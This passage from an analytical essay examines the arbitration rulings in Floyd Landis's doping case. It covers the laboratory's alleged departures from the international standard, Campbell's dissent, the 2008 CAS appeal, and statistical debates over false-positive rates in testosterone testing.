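Most of Landis's other complaints failed because he could not point to a rule that LNDD had broken. Bruce Goldberger, who directed a forensic toxicology laboratory in Florida, testified for Landis that a laboratory should record every transfer of a specimen between people. The majority agreed that this might be better practice, and noted that the WADA-accredited laboratories in Los Angeles and Montreal did this. But WADA did not require it, so LNDD's failure to do it was "of no consequence in rebutting the presumption".

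The majority twice relied on the word "should". The ISL stated that a method "should avoid interference" from other substances in the urine, so the majority held that a chromatogram with interference was not a breach. WADA's custody document stated that a laboratory "should" complete the record whenever possession of a sample changed. The majority read this as optional inside a locked area of the laboratory and remarked that the drafters could have written "shall" or "must".

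The majority did not read "should" consistently. The rule on corrections also used "should" when it called for a single line, initials and a date, yet the majority found a departure from that rule. The rule forbade white-out in stronger terms, but the faults the majority described were crossings-out and missing initials and dates. If the majority had read "should" the same way in both rules, then arguably both these faults and the unrecorded transfers would have been departures, or neither would.

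The majority was uneasy about the result. It said that forensic and research laboratories seemed to work to more rigorous standards than WADA's, and that doping laboratories had "a shelter from the standards of other types of labs". It asked whether the presumption was too lenient, but left the question to others because it was outside the panel's jurisdiction.

The leniency probably came from the ISL itself, and from the rule that a laboratory need meet no other standard, rather than from the presumption. The presumption settles only who must prove compliance. Even if USADA had had to prove from the start that LNDD followed the ISL, the unrecorded transfers and untidy chromatograms would still have complied on the majority's reading.

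### Many small errors

Landis also argued that LNDD had made so many mistakes that nobody should trust its results, whether or not each mistake broke a rule. The laboratory had no training programme for the isotope instruments and no manual for the one it used on his samples. On the day of the A sample's isotope test, the pressure in that instrument was 5.2 millionths of a millibar, above the stated limit of 5. The staff had started the newer instrument without removing its lifting rings. Davis, who watched the technicians work, concluded that they did not understand the machines or the software.

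Landis acknowledged that these complaints did not directly involve a specific rule. The majority wrote that the training seemed to lack the rigour it would expect, given the enormous consequences for athletes, and that the other matters gave "some cause for concern". But it found that none of them violated the ISL, so the presumption stood. Maurice Suh, Landis's lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that by considering the errors one at a time, the majority had missed "the terrible effect of a series of them".

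This complaint has some force, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a laboratory makes ten errors, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a false positive. A panel that looks at each error separately will be 98 per cent sure every time that that error didn't cause a false positive. But the chance that at least one of the ten did is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

Real errors are not independent in this way, because one good check can rule out several at once. Brenna testified that a pressure fault would have disturbed the control results, and they were not disturbed. The lifting rings were on an instrument that LNDD did not use for the original Stage 17 tests. The true risk was therefore probably much lower than the number of errors suggests.

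The majority could have given that answer, but it mostly asked whether the laboratory had breached a rule. That was the right question about the presumption, since errors that break no rule do not amount to a departure, however many there are. But USADA also had to prove the whole charge to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, and in deciding whether it has done so, a panel may surely consider whether the people who ran the test were competent.

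### Campbell's dissent

Campbell's dissent in the American Arbitration Association case begins from the view that LNDD was not trustworthy, and its most serious charge concerns the order of the isotope tests. A laboratory runs an athlete's sample in a sequence with several controls. The controls show how the instrument was working at that time, so they can validate only their own sequence. If a control fails, the laboratory should reject the sequence. An analyst who replaces the failed control with a good one from another sequence hides the failure, which Campbell called "cherry picking".

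He thought the documents showed on their face that LNDD had done this for both the A and the B sample. Nobody could find out why, because the laboratory had deleted the other data. Claire Frelat, who ran the isotope test on the B sample, confirmed that only the technicians would have known what happened to the deleted data. Campbell asked the panel's expert, Francesco Botrè, who could not work out where the data came from either, though Campbell accepted that this was not evidence in the case. Campbell thought LNDD had broken two ISL rules, one requiring an audit trail and the other requiring records from which another competent analyst could evaluate the tests. He concluded that the burden had therefore shifted and that USADA had offered nothing to meet it. He acknowledged that proving a negative was "virtually impossible", quoting the CAS award in the case of the cyclist Iñigo Landaluce.

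The majority answered parts of this. It accepted that there was an unexplained gap of more than five hours between a control and one fraction of the A sample, and a gap of more than four and a half hours in the B sequence. Frelat explained that one of the B delays occurred because the sample was not ready. The ISL did not require an unbroken run. On the deleted data, the majority rejected any suggestion of a conspiracy against Landis because the technicians did not know whose urine they were testing.

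This does not really answer Campbell, because a technician could discard a failed control to avoid repeating a day's work without knowing the athlete's name. The majority had a better argument in its discussion of the manual corrections. Christiane Ayotte, the director of the Montreal laboratory, testified that the audit-trail rule covered only changes to data already reported. But the rule began with "all data entry", which sounds wider, and it used the word "shall". If Campbell was right about its scope, USADA had to show that the deleted results would not have helped Landis, and reprocessing the surviving files could not show that about the deleted ones.

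Campbell next argued that if LNDD could not get the easy T/E test right, there was little reason to trust it with the harder isotope test. The majority answered that the two tests were separate and that the isotope test could stand alone. That is correct as law, but it does not resolve the worry about competence. A better reply is that the technicians had followed an accredited T/E procedure that was itself wrong. The error reflects badly on the people who wrote and approved the procedure, but it is only weak evidence about how well anyone operated the isotope instrument.

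On the chain of custody, Campbell relied on the laboratory's own witness. Cynthia Mongongu, who ran the isotope test on the A sample, testified that at 11:25 on 22 July 2006 she gave the A bottle to a colleague, Esther Cerpolini, who measured the density and acidity of the urine. The custody records showed neither measurement, and they did not show the bottle with Cerpolini until more than an hour later. The majority preferred the records because Mongongu was recalling events from ten months earlier, through an interpreter, and perhaps had not understood the questions. It also reasoned that testimony may fill gaps in a proper record but cannot destroy it. That makes a written record very hard to challenge, since the people best placed to know that it is wrong are those whose movements it describes. The majority had a stronger fallback argument, which was that the B sample, from a separate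 bottle, had given the same result.

The majority did not directly answer several of Campbell's points. One concerned a log of reference solutions for January to June 2006. Somebody had changed the date on two entries from 16 March 2007 to 6 March 2006, and all the entries were in the same handwriting. Landis suggested that LNDD had fabricated the log afterwards. Campbell noted that USADA did not rebut this, and the majority did not mention it.

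The majority also did not discuss the main evidence of John Amory, a University of Washington professor who sat on USADA's own review board and testified for Landis without pay. Amory said that 5-alpha and 5-beta should move together after a dose of testosterone, but only 5-alpha was past the limit in the Stage 17 sample. He also found it inconsistent that the extra samples from other stages tested positive for synthetic testosterone while their T/E ratios were normal.

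Campbell also argued that the Los Angeles laboratory would have reported the same sample as negative, because it required two metabolites past the limit and LNDD required only one. He said the Australian laboratory also required two. The majority's general answer to such comparisons was that WADA had set the standard and other laboratories' requirements were irrelevant. That answer is hard to reconcile with the ISL's aim of uniform results. If Campbell was right, whether Landis kept his title depended partly on which accredited laboratory tested his sample.

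### The laboratory ethics code

Landis's lawyers called the ISL's code of ethics for laboratories a "Code of Silence". Under WADA's 2004 text, a laboratory should not give expert testimony that would call into question "the scientific validity of work performed in the anti-doping program", or provide testing services in an athlete's defence. The code also forbade staff to do anything detrimental to the anti-doping programme.

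Campbell quoted only the clause on detrimental conduct and conceded that it did not expressly stop a director from testifying for an athlete. His evidence was about how directors understood the clause. Ayotte admitted at the hearing that, because of it, she would not testify for an athlete even if she knew an accredited laboratory had made a mistake. Don Catlin, the former director of the Los Angeles laboratory, said WADA had rebuked him for testifying for an athlete, although USADA had asked him to.

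Campbell thought Ayotte's testimony in this case showed the harm. She said LNDD had reported its T/E result on a good scientific basis, then had to admit under cross-examination that the laboratory had not identified the three ions the rules required. She, Catlin and Wilhelm Schänzer, the director of the Cologne institute, had all reviewed LNDD's documents carefully, but none had raised the mixed sequences.

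The majority saw no conflict between the code and truthful testimony. It noted that the code listed perjury as misconduct, and it said that assuming laboratory directors would lie under oath was dangerous. Ayotte had said that if she saw a problem that could have changed a result, she would find a way to tell the testing authority. Catlin had once given testimony for USADA that hurt an accredited laboratory, apparently in the same episode that led to WADA's rebuke. The majority added that the code kept WADA neutral, because its reputation for impartial testing would suffer if its personnel testified for athletes.

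A neutral body would keep its scientists from testifying for either side, but these directors regularly testified for the prosecution. The majority also responded to an accusation of lying, when the more serious problem was which directors chose to testify. Catlin said that if he had not thought the result positive, he would have had nothing to do with the case. A tribunal therefore doesn't hear from directors who disagree with the laboratory. The majority gave weight to the unanimous view of five experts, all called by USADA, that the Stage 17 chromatograms were reliable. Three of the five were current or former heads of WADA-accredited laboratories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

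Weston describes a second disadvantage for athletes, who have to search the world for experts outside the accredited laboratories, only for the prosecution to criticise those experts for not knowing how the laboratories work. The majority criticised Goldberger on similar grounds, observing that WADA had not accredited his laboratory and that he could not cite a WADA rule to support his view of custody records.

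WADA later changed the code but kept the clause that had caused most of the trouble. In the version that the sports lawyer St Cyr Clarke (2016) quotes in *Do WADA’s anti-doping regulations restrict athletes’ access to impartial experts?*, laboratory staff were expected to give independent testimony if either side called them, but laboratories were still not to give testimony that would "intentionally question" the programme's scientific validity. St Cyr Clarke reports that scientists affiliated with WADA had declined to testify because they were afraid to say publicly that the doping authority was wrong.

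### Strict liability for laboratories

Campbell proposed a remedy that went well beyond the case. Because athletes are strictly liable, he thought laboratories should be strictly liable for any failure to follow the rules and sound scientific practice. He did not say what would follow from this, but the natural reading is that any departure would defeat the finding, and the anti-doping organisation would lose its chance to prove the departure harmless.

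The proposal would let a missing initial clear an athlete whose A and B samples were both plainly positive, though its symmetry is appealing. The 2003 Code gave the prosecution a chance to prove that a departure was harmless precisely to avoid that result. The proposal would also make the "should" and "must" questions, which the majority had handled unevenly, more important, since every case would depend on whether there had been a breach. Campbell's complaint about the existing rule is harder to dismiss, because Landis had proved three departures, with resources that hardly any other athlete could match, and still lost his title.

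## The Landis appeal, 2008: no departure found

Landis appealed to CAS in October 2007. A new panel of David Williams of New Zealand (president), David Rivkin of the United States and Jan Paulsson of France heard the case in New York over five days in March 2008. It dismissed the appeal on 30 June, this time without a dissent. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008), the panel found no departures from the ISL, whereas the first panel had found three.

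The appeal was a fresh hearing, not a review of the first decision. Richard Young, USADA's lawyer, accepted this but suggested using the first decision as a guide, since Landis was repeating nearly all his earlier arguments. Williams replied that it was "not for us to decide whether they were right or wrong". USADA had won the first case, but it still benefited from starting again. The T/E charge was no longer in issue, so neither was the departure over the three ions. The late linearity check no longer counted as a departure because of a newly found document, and the improper corrections no longer counted because the panel read the custody rules more loosely.

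### The ISL as written

The panel thought that several of Landis's experts were in effect rewriting the ISL to make it stricter. It held that it had to take the ISL "as it is written and reasonably construed", and that proving a breach of a stricter standard did not rebut the presumption. Joseph de Pencier's *Legal Lessons from the Landis Decision* (2008), a note for ANADO, the international association of anti-doping organisations, likewise concludes that tribunals will apply the rules as they stand, whatever one party thinks they should have been.

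This approach favoured the laboratory on custody records. WADA's 2004 text required a laboratory's custody procedures to "incorporate the concepts presented in" the Technical Document on custody. The panel concluded that laboratories had to comply with the document's concepts but not its literal terms.

The panel had a basis for this in the ISL, which uses the word "concepts". But Technical Documents became part of the ISL once WADA issued them, and this one contained firm rules. For example, a custody record "must contain the name or initials of the individual". Landis complained that LNDD had identified its technicians by number, which looks like a plain breach. The panel did not address the point directly, but held that a chain of custody exists as long as the records identify each person who had the bottle, which a number does. The panel never explained how to tell a concept from a detail,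 so it is hard to know what an athlete would have to prove to show a departure from this document.

Applying the same reading, the new panel reversed the first panel's ruling on crossings-out and missing initials. It found too little evidence of a breach, partly because the corrections neither confused the sample's identity nor covered up errors. That is a good reason to think the corrections were harmless, but the question at this stage was whether the laboratory had broken the rules.

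### Had anyone accredited the method?

Landis challenged the presumption itself with a new argument. The panel interpreted the presumption as applying to laboratories "accredited for a particular test", so if LNDD's accreditation had not covered its isotope method, USADA would have had to prove from the start that the laboratory had followed the ISL.

Bruce Goldberger pointed out that the accreditation documents did not list M-AN-52, the isotope method's written procedure for the GC/MS run that identifies the steroids. The documents also gave the uncertainty as 20 per cent instead of 0.8. Landis said COFRAC, the French accreditation body, corrected the figure only after he raised it in a pleading. His lawyers added that Claire Frelat, who demonstrated the method to the auditor in February 2006, did not finish her training until the end of that month.

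USADA relied on a declaration by Robin Leguy of LNDD. He said that COFRAC had received M-AN-52 before the audit, and that many other procedures were also missing from the documents because they were all parts of one accredited method. The panel accepted this, noting that Landis's lawyers had chosen not to cross-examine him. It also accepted that the corrected uncertainty applied from 1 May 2006, the date of the original document. The panel thought Frelat's training made her competent for her tasks, even if her experience was limited.

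The ruling on uncertainty is convincing, because LNDD had sent COFRAC the study behind the 0.8 figure before the audit, months before anyone tested Landis. USADA may also have had a simpler answer on M-AN-52, though the panel did not rely on it. WADA's 2004 text allowed "flexible accreditation", under which a laboratory could add or modify a method without the accreditation body's approval if it validated the method and submitted it at the next audit.

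### The August linearity test

To check linearity, a technician runs carbon dioxide through the isotope instrument at different pressures and sees whether the measured isotope ratio stays nearly constant. The first panel had found a departure because LNDD had not done this every month. According to Landis, LNDD found the record of an August 2006 check three weeks after that ruling.

Landis called the record a forgery. Its file name was of a different type from the others, a printout of the instrument's stored files did not list it, and it turned up in a place that LNDD should have searched before the first hearing. USADA answered that the laboratory had overlooked it. Frelat testified that she was satisfied it was the original, and the panel believed her. The panel held that LNDD had followed its own procedure and so had not breached the ISL. It therefore did not decide whether breaking a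 laboratory's own procedure can be a departure, as the first panel had thought.

This reasoning has a gap. The August check fell between those of 31 July and 25 September, so it does not shorten the 35-day interval between the June and July checks, which the first panel had found too long. The ruling makes sense only if "monthly" means once in each calendar month. That is a natural reading, but the panel did not say it was adopting it.

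The parties also disputed how much variation was acceptable. The first hearing had raised limits of 0.3 and 0.7. On appeal there was a third, 0.4, which came from the manual for a related instrument and which USADA said the laboratory used. The panel did not choose between them, because it accepted the evidence of Jeanine Jumeau, who had written the instruments' software and parts of their manuals. She calculated that non-linearity could have changed the result by at most 0.01 if the checks were within 0.3, and by at most 0.03 if they were within 0.4. Landis's 5-alpha value in the A sample was 2.34 beyond the −3.8 limit. Jumeau gave no figure for 0.7, but the error would have to be about 78 times her maximum for 0.4 to account for that gap.

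### Manual integration and the missing audit trail

Landis objected both to correcting peaks by hand, known as manual integration, and to the lack of any record of the corrections. On manual integration, the panel preferred the evidence of Jumeau and three other USADA experts to that of Simon Davis, and held that the practice was scientifically sound. USADA also pointed out that Davis had conceded it was "virtually always" necessary with LNDD's older software.

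Frelat testified that her aim with the B sample was to "confirm the first analysis which had given a positive result". Landis argued after the hearing that she was therefore not independent, especially as she was checking her superior's work. The panel answered that the ISL required only a different analyst, and that nothing suggested she had adjusted the peaks to match. Both answers are fair, but an analyst who knows the expected result may lean towards it unintentionally, and a record of Frelat's corrections would have helped to rule that out.

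In arguing about the missing records, Landis relied on the two ISL rules that Christopher Campbell had cited in his dissent, one about audit trails and the other about keeping records that another analyst could follow. Davis testified that the technicians could have complied by clicking a prompt to save their settings. USADA relied on Christiane Ayotte, who read the audit-trail rule narrowly because, she said, a technician who integrates by hand is creating data, not altering records. USADA added that the printed chromatograms showed the final peak limits.

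The panel agreed with USADA. It held that both rules were meant to deter laboratories from reworking finished data, not to make technicians produce "reams of documentation". That purpose is sensible but hard to reconcile with the audit-trail rule's opening words, "all data entry". The panel had refused to make the ISL stricter than its text, but here it arguably made it more lenient. It added that a clear record of the final settings guaranteed that nobody had manipulated the data to reach a positive result. The record cannot guarantee this, because the final settings do not show how many others a technician tried first.

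LNDD's habit of recording over earlier runs is more troubling. Cynthia Mongongu had testified that because one run "was not correct", she ran the sample again and saved it under the same number, which deleted the first run. Frelat admitted doing the same. This was the basis of Campbell's most serious charge, but the appeal panel dealt with it mainly in a footnote, where it found the laboratory's explanations credible. Frelat gave mundane reasons, such as forgetting to centre a peak or close a valve.

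Those explanations may well be true. But WADA's 2004 text also required laboratories to document each repeat confirmation of an A sample, and the panel did not discuss that rule. It is arguable whether injecting the same prepared urine again counts as a repeat confirmation. If it does, that rule was a better one for Landis to rely on than the ones he chose.

### Who had the bottle?

Landis complained that LNDD's custody records showed when a technician had worked with the sample, but not when the technician had received the bottle, from whom, or when it was returned. Two records conflicted on who had taken the A bottle out of the refrigerator and when. Myriam Garcia, who had filled in one of them, said she had made a mistake, but on the stand she could not remember writing her statement, signed two weeks before the hearing, until counsel had prompted her more than three times.

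USADA explained that Garcia had confused two colleagues surnamed Martin, and that the other record, filled in by the Martin who had done the work, was correct. USADA had also added evidence since the first hearing, including witness statements and a plan of the laboratory. This was allowed because the custody document included testimony in the complete record.

The panel found no breach. Garcia seemed clear about the testing itself, and Landis's lawyers had not cross-examined most of the other custody witnesses. The panel gave Goldberger's criticisms little weight because his laboratory did not follow the ISL. USADA had the stronger case in this dispute, but partly because it could use the memories of the people who had made the records to repair them nearly two years later.

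### Harmless in any event

On most issues the panel added that even if there had been a departure, it would not have caused the finding. *CAS delivers final blow to Landis legal challenge* (Zalewski, 2008) noted that the panel repeated this throughout the award. On manual integration, the panel relied on the May 2007 reprocessing, in which Landis's result was still positive without the manual corrections, although the overwritten runs could not be recovered. On interference from other substances in the urine, it accepted that any contaminants were present in amounts too small, and had isotope values too ordinary, to affect the result. Landis would therefore probably have lost even if the panel had read the ISL as generously as he wanted.

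On custody, the panel reasoned that because nobody disputed whose urine it was and the bottle had never left the controlled area, only deliberate tampering by a technician could have affected the result. It considered such tampering "fanciful". This reasoning leaves out accidents, such as contamination or a mix-up of the small portions taken from the bottle. The B sample largely addresses this concern, since the same accident would have had to happen twice.

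The panel was not careful about who had to prove that a departure from the rules was harmless. The 2003 Code put that burden on USADA, but in a dispute over a badly kept maintenance log, the panel remarked that nobody had proved that the error "would have affected" the finding. The remark did not change the outcome, because the panel had found no departure. If it had found one, the remark would have wrongly put the burden on Landis.

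### The auditor who raised no objection

LNDD had the presumption of compliance because COFRAC had accredited it. The panel also used COFRAC's audit as evidence that particular practices complied with the ISL. The auditor had reviewed the manual integration procedure and watched Frelat carry it out, and the panel reasoned that the auditor "would surely have noted a deficiency" if there had been one. The panel applied the same reasoning to LNDD's peak identification and quality controls.

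This looks like counting the same evidence twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 laboratory procedures break a rule and auditors catch 7 of those 10. Of the 93 procedures that pass, 3 break a rule, or about 3 per cent. A tribunal that starts from 3 per cent because a procedure passed its audit, then lowers the figure again because the auditor had no complaint, will end up at about 1 per cent without learning anything new.

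The panel has a reasonable defence. The presumption determines who must prove what, and it need not count as evidence. If the panel gave the audit weight only when it considered Landis's proof, it counted the audit once. An auditor's view is also relevant to whether a written procedure meets the standard, and much of the dispute over manual integration was about that question.

The weight that the appeal panel gave to the audit is harder to defend. COFRAC's accreditation had also covered the T/E procedure, which the first panel found had breached an explicit rule, so the auditors had already missed a deficiency at this laboratory. The appeal panel did not mention this when it drew conclusions from the auditors' silence. A tribunal should also decide for itself whether "all data entry" includes a technician's corrections, because that is a question about what a rule means. Finally, the panel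 began its footnote on the overwritten runs by observing that COFRAC had fully accredited the isotope analysis, but the February audit was no evidence about failed runs that summer.

The panel did not hear from the auditor either. WADAwatch's *All the King's Men and the Emperor's New Clothes (Part TWO)* (2008), a post on a blog hostile to WADA, criticised USADA for listing the auditor as a witness and then not calling them. Landis's lawyers share the blame, because they could have tested Leguy's account by cross-examining him. But Leguy worked for the laboratory, and although he could describe what COFRAC had received, only the auditor could explain whether they had considered the audit-trail rule when they watched Frelat work.

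### Experts with ties to WADA

The panel accepted Ayotte's opinion over those of all Landis's experts on every matter she covered. Landis argued that the laboratory code of ethics gave her, as director of the Montreal laboratory, a conflict of interest. She agreed that she had never testified directly for an athlete challenging a result, but called it "simply absurd" to suggest that she would support wrong results. She said she had advised the international athletics federation on laboratory findings for years and had sometimes recommended dropping a case.

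The panel found her objective and fair-minded. Landis also objected to J. Thomas Brenna because he had received WADA grants. The panel answered that both experts had substantial experience with isotope analysis and an interest in keeping their reputations for unbiased work.

The argument from reputation is weak, since it applies equally to the experts on the other side. Ayotte's account of her advisory work is more persuasive, because it shows that she sometimes disagreed with laboratories. But she did so before there was a charge, so no tribunal would hear her disagreement. Like Don Catlin at the first hearing, she also said she would not have testified unless she believed the result was positive, so her honesty does not answer the complaint about which directors testify.

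Experience was a better reason, but relying on it disadvantages athletes, as Weston described, because they have to find their experts outside the accredited laboratories. This matters most for questions such as what custody records a laboratory needs, and less for the physics of the isotope test, where USADA could also call Jumeau and Dwight Matthews, who had belonged to the group that invented the technique.

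Landis's experts weakened their own credibility. One of them, Goodman, had copied passages of Landis's appeal brief into his statement, including its mistakes. He also conceded that he did not really know whether small contaminants had interfered with the result. The experts' statements all declared that a ban on this evidence would be "morally and ethically wrong", and Goldberger admitted that Landis's lawyers had written those words. The panel saw much force in USADA's complaint that most of these experts had acted as advocates. This gave it good reason to prefer Ayotte's evidence, with little need to rely on her position.

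The new panel considered John Amory's argument that the four metabolites should rise and fall together, which the first majority had passed over. USADA's experts replied that the response varies with the person, the dose and how the testosterone enters the body. The panel noted that Amory's data did not cover testosterone gel or combinations of different forms, and held the science inconclusive. The presumption did not settle this dispute, because it was about whether the finding was true, not whether LNDD had followed the ISL. The panel treated the uncertainty as a reason to reject Landis's argument, though USADA had to prove the charge as a whole.

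### The allegations of fraud

Besides alleging incompetence, Landis claimed that LNDD had produced at least four fraudulent documents, including the August linearity test and Garcia's statement, and that LNDD and USADA had made false statements to win the case. The panel found "no evidence at all" of fraud or false statements.

The disputed documents included the log of reference solutions, whose altered dates and uniform handwriting had troubled Campbell. Agnes Gaillard, the technician who had filled it in, explained that she had recopied an earlier log. That would account for the handwriting, and someone copying it in March 2007 might easily write that year by mistake. Landis had insisted that she attend the first hearing but never called her to testify. His lawyer raised the alleged fraud only in closing argument, when USADA could no longer reply. She was available by telephone for the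 appeal, but his lawyers again did not call her to testify. Landis could still fairly complain that USADA had not made clear from the start that the log was a copy.

Another was the maintenance log for the GC/MS instrument. LNDD's documents listed different separating columns for the two instruments, and both sides agreed that the columns had to be the same to identify the steroids correctly by when they came out. A service engineer named Le Petit testified that he fitted his own column whenever he serviced the instrument and then put the customer's back. He could not remember doing so on this occasion but said he "must absolutely have changed it". USADA said somebody had then forgotten to correct the name in the log. The panel believed Le Petit and attributed the log's out-of-order entries to an administrative error.

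Davis had written that LNDD covered up its errors "for the purpose of establishing an anti-doping violation". When Paulsson questioned him, he said he did not think the technicians had set out to mislead anyone. Williams suggested that Davis had just corrected a very serious allegation, but Davis said he stood by his statement.

The panel conceded that some of LNDD's practices were "less than ideal". It distinguished bad laboratory practice and other "honest inadequacy" from dishonesty, and thought some of Landis's experts had failed to see the difference. The panel drew this distinction when dealing with fraud. It does not excuse a departure, because an honest mistake that breaks the ISL still shifts the burden to the anti-doping organisation. WADAwatch nevertheless took "honest inadequacy" to mean that the panel was lowering the standard for laboratories.

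The allegations probably harmed Landis's better arguments. He did not need to make a claim about LNDD's motives to prove a departure. By accusing the technicians of lying, he made their honesty a central question, and once the panel decided they were truthful, it could use their testimony to explain the gaps in their records.

### The costs order

The panel upheld the two-year ban, which ran from 30 January 2007. USADA had wanted it to start later because Landis had ridden in the Leadville 100, a mountain bike race in Colorado, in August 2007. The panel refused because the organisers had assured him that he could take part.

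The panel then ordered Landis to pay USADA $100,000. Each side in a CAS case advances its own costs, but the panel could reallocate them based on the outcome and the parties' conduct and finances. The panel said Landis had pursued every challenge that the first panel had rejected, some of them "barely arguable", and had kept alleging misconduct without evidence. It also said he had demanded that witnesses come to New York for cross-examination and then not called them. USADA said there were nine such witnesses and that their travel, hotels and meals cost about $60,000.

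WADAwatch complained that the panel had not explained the remaining $40,000. The panel did describe the award as compensation for part of USADA's legal fees, but it showed no calculation. Its reasons concerned only the outcome and Landis's conduct, not what he could afford, although the Associated Press' *Cyclist Floyd Landis Loses CAS Appeal* (2008) described him as reportedly "hurting financially". USADA had argued that without such an order, solid cases against famous athletes would become ruinous for anti-doping agencies. The prospect of paying the agency's costs as well as their own might keep athletes with less money than Landis from appealing.

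## Was the laboratory right? Critics, replies and Landis's admission, 2008 to 2011

After losing the appeal, Landis asked an American federal court in September 2008 to set the CAS award aside, and in December the parties withdrew the case for good, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Pro Cyclist Floyd Landis Admits Defrauding Donors* (2012). By then scientists were arguing about how often such a test gives a positive result for somebody who has not doped. Neither panel had needed to decide that question. They had asked whether LNDD followed the ISL and whether any lapse mattered.

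### Berry's objection

Donald Berry, a biostatistician at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center, argued in *The science of doping*, a commentary published in *Nature* on 7 August 2008, that nobody can say how strongly a positive result points to doping without knowing the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of users the test detects, and specificity is the share of non-users it correctly clears.

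For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 riders use testosterone and the test catches 50 of them. If its specificity is 99 per cent, it also flags 9 of the 900 clean riders, so 50 of the 59 positives (85 per cent) are right. If its specificity is 95 per cent, it flags 45 clean riders, and only 50 of the 95 positives (53 per cent) are right. The laboratory may have followed every rule in both cases, so a tribunal cannot tell them apart without knowing the specificity.

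Berry then turned to Landis, who had given eight samples during the Tour. If the test's specificity is 95 per cent, a clean rider has about a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) of testing negative on all eight samples, and so about a 34 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Berry assumed the 95 per cent figure, because his complaint was that nobody had established the real one. At 99 per cent, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 8 per cent.

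Fischer and Berry, in *Statisticians Introduce Science to International Doping Agency*, later described the kind of study that would supply the missing figures. The investigators would fix the statistical analysis in advance. They would know which athletes had taken a substance, how much and when, but the athletes and the sample collectors would not. Fischer and Berry wrote that nothing in doping control approached this rigour.

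The presumption of compliance does not address Berry's criticism, because a laboratory could follow the ISL perfectly and still use a method that gives a false positive for one clean athlete in twenty. Faber (2009), in slides on the quality of anti-doping science, similarly complained that outside checks on laboratories focused on procedures such as the chain of custody and largely ignored the underlying science.

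### Eight screens and one isotope test

However, the figure of 34 per cent does not describe what LNDD did. The laboratory ran the T/E screen on all eight samples, but at first it ran the isotope test only on the one the screen had flagged. A clean rider would therefore have been reported positive only if both tests were wrong about the same sample. If each test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean samples, and the errors were independent, the chance of this would be 0.25 per cent for one sample and about 2 per cent over eight. Testing the B sample would lower the chance further, unless the fault lay in the method itself.

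Chance errors are also an unlikely explanation for the later tests on the seven other samples, four of which were positive. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, four or more false positives would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of seven tests. A systematic fault in the laboratory's method could still have produced the four positives.

But the 2 per cent depends on an invented error rate for the isotope test, just as Berry's 34 per cent depended on an assumed specificity. The Dutch consultant Klaas Faber, a critic of the conviction, gave some real figures in *Floyd Landis*, a letter to *Clinica Chimica Acta* (Faber, 2010). He quoted a survey covering 130,018 samples, to which 25 of the 33 accredited doping laboratories had replied. In 2005 they had reported 955 samples with a T/E ratio between 4 and 6, a range newly open to investigation because the trigger had fallen from 6:1 to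 4:1 that year (Cyclingnews, *The science behind the Landis case*). The laboratories ran the isotope test on 789 samples and found testosterone or a related compound in only 2.

For higher ratios, the survey gave these isotope results:

| T/E ratio | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 11 | 14 | 44% |
| 15 to 20 | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Above 20 | 26 | 1 | 96% |

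Faber used the survey to show that a high T/E ratio often does not prove doping. He added that until isotope testing arrived, anti-doping authorities had treated the ratio as sufficient proof. This is a serious criticism of the old convictions. He also wanted a similar validation of the isotope test, but wrote that none seemed to exist.

His own figures allow a rough estimate of the isotope test's false-positive rate. If nearly all of the 789 riders and other athletes were clean, the test wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 400 of them, even if both positives were false. With so few positives, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, but 5 per cent is unlikely. The share of confirmed results also rises steadily with the T/E ratio, as one would expect if both tests respond to the same doping.

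The survey pooled laboratories with different criteria, so its error rate may be too low for LNDD, which needed only one metabolite past the limit where some laboratories needed two. A low error rate is also less reassuring when very few of the people tested have doped. Both of the positives among the 789 could have been false, and a positive isotope result from an athlete with a ratio of about 5 would then have meant little. But an error rate of 1 in 400 could explain almost none of the 11 positives among athletes with ratios of 10 to 15.

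Landis's ratio was about 5 in the screens and about 11 in the confirmations that the first panel threw out. In law the isotope finding did not depend on the ratio, but the finding is more believable if the ratio really was 11. Landis's 5-alpha values also strengthened USADA's case because they were about twice the limit, and clean people presumably reach such values less often than values just past the limit of 3.

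### The anti-doping scientists reply

*Nature* printed three letters in response to Berry on 11 September 2008. One of them, *Doping* by Sottas, Saudan and colleagues (2008), announced a "paradigm shift" in testing. The group had published work on comparing an athlete's T/E ratio with that athlete's own earlier results instead of a single limit for everyone.

Larry Bowers, a scientist at USADA, gave a fuller answer in *The International Antidoping System and Why It Works* (2009). He accepted that Berry's statistical reasoning was sound but thought Berry knew too little about steroids. According to Bowers, Berry was wrong to suggest that metabolites of synthetic anabolic steroids might occur naturally. Bowers also said Berry had overlooked how much a confirmation test, and the detection of several metabolites, raise the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is for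 a user than for a non-user.

The point about confirmation tests helps in Landis's case, for the reasons already given. The point about synthetic steroids does not, because every human body makes testosterone. The point about several metabolites helps less than Bowers implied, because only one of Landis's four metabolites was past LNDD's limit in both samples.

Bowers also defended the scientific basis of the thresholds for natural substances. For the pregnancy hormone hCG, researchers had analysed 1,400 urine samples from men and derived a limit of 5 units per litre. Another 120 samples all fell below that limit, but the authorities still began with a higher limit of 10. In a study of 1,200 women, none exceeded WADA's threshold for norandrosterone, a breakdown product of nandrolone.

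A result like the one for norandrosterone provides half of what Berry asked for. If 1,200 clean people produce no false positives, one can be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is below about 0.25 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be 0.9975¹²⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. Bowers gave no comparable count for the isotope test. He cited a review showing that the test could distinguish natural from synthetic testosterone, but that does not establish how often it fails. LNDD's uncertainty of 0.8 does not establish this either, because it comes from repeated measurements of one pool of urine, which cannot show how much clean people differ.

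### Blackledge and the instrument data

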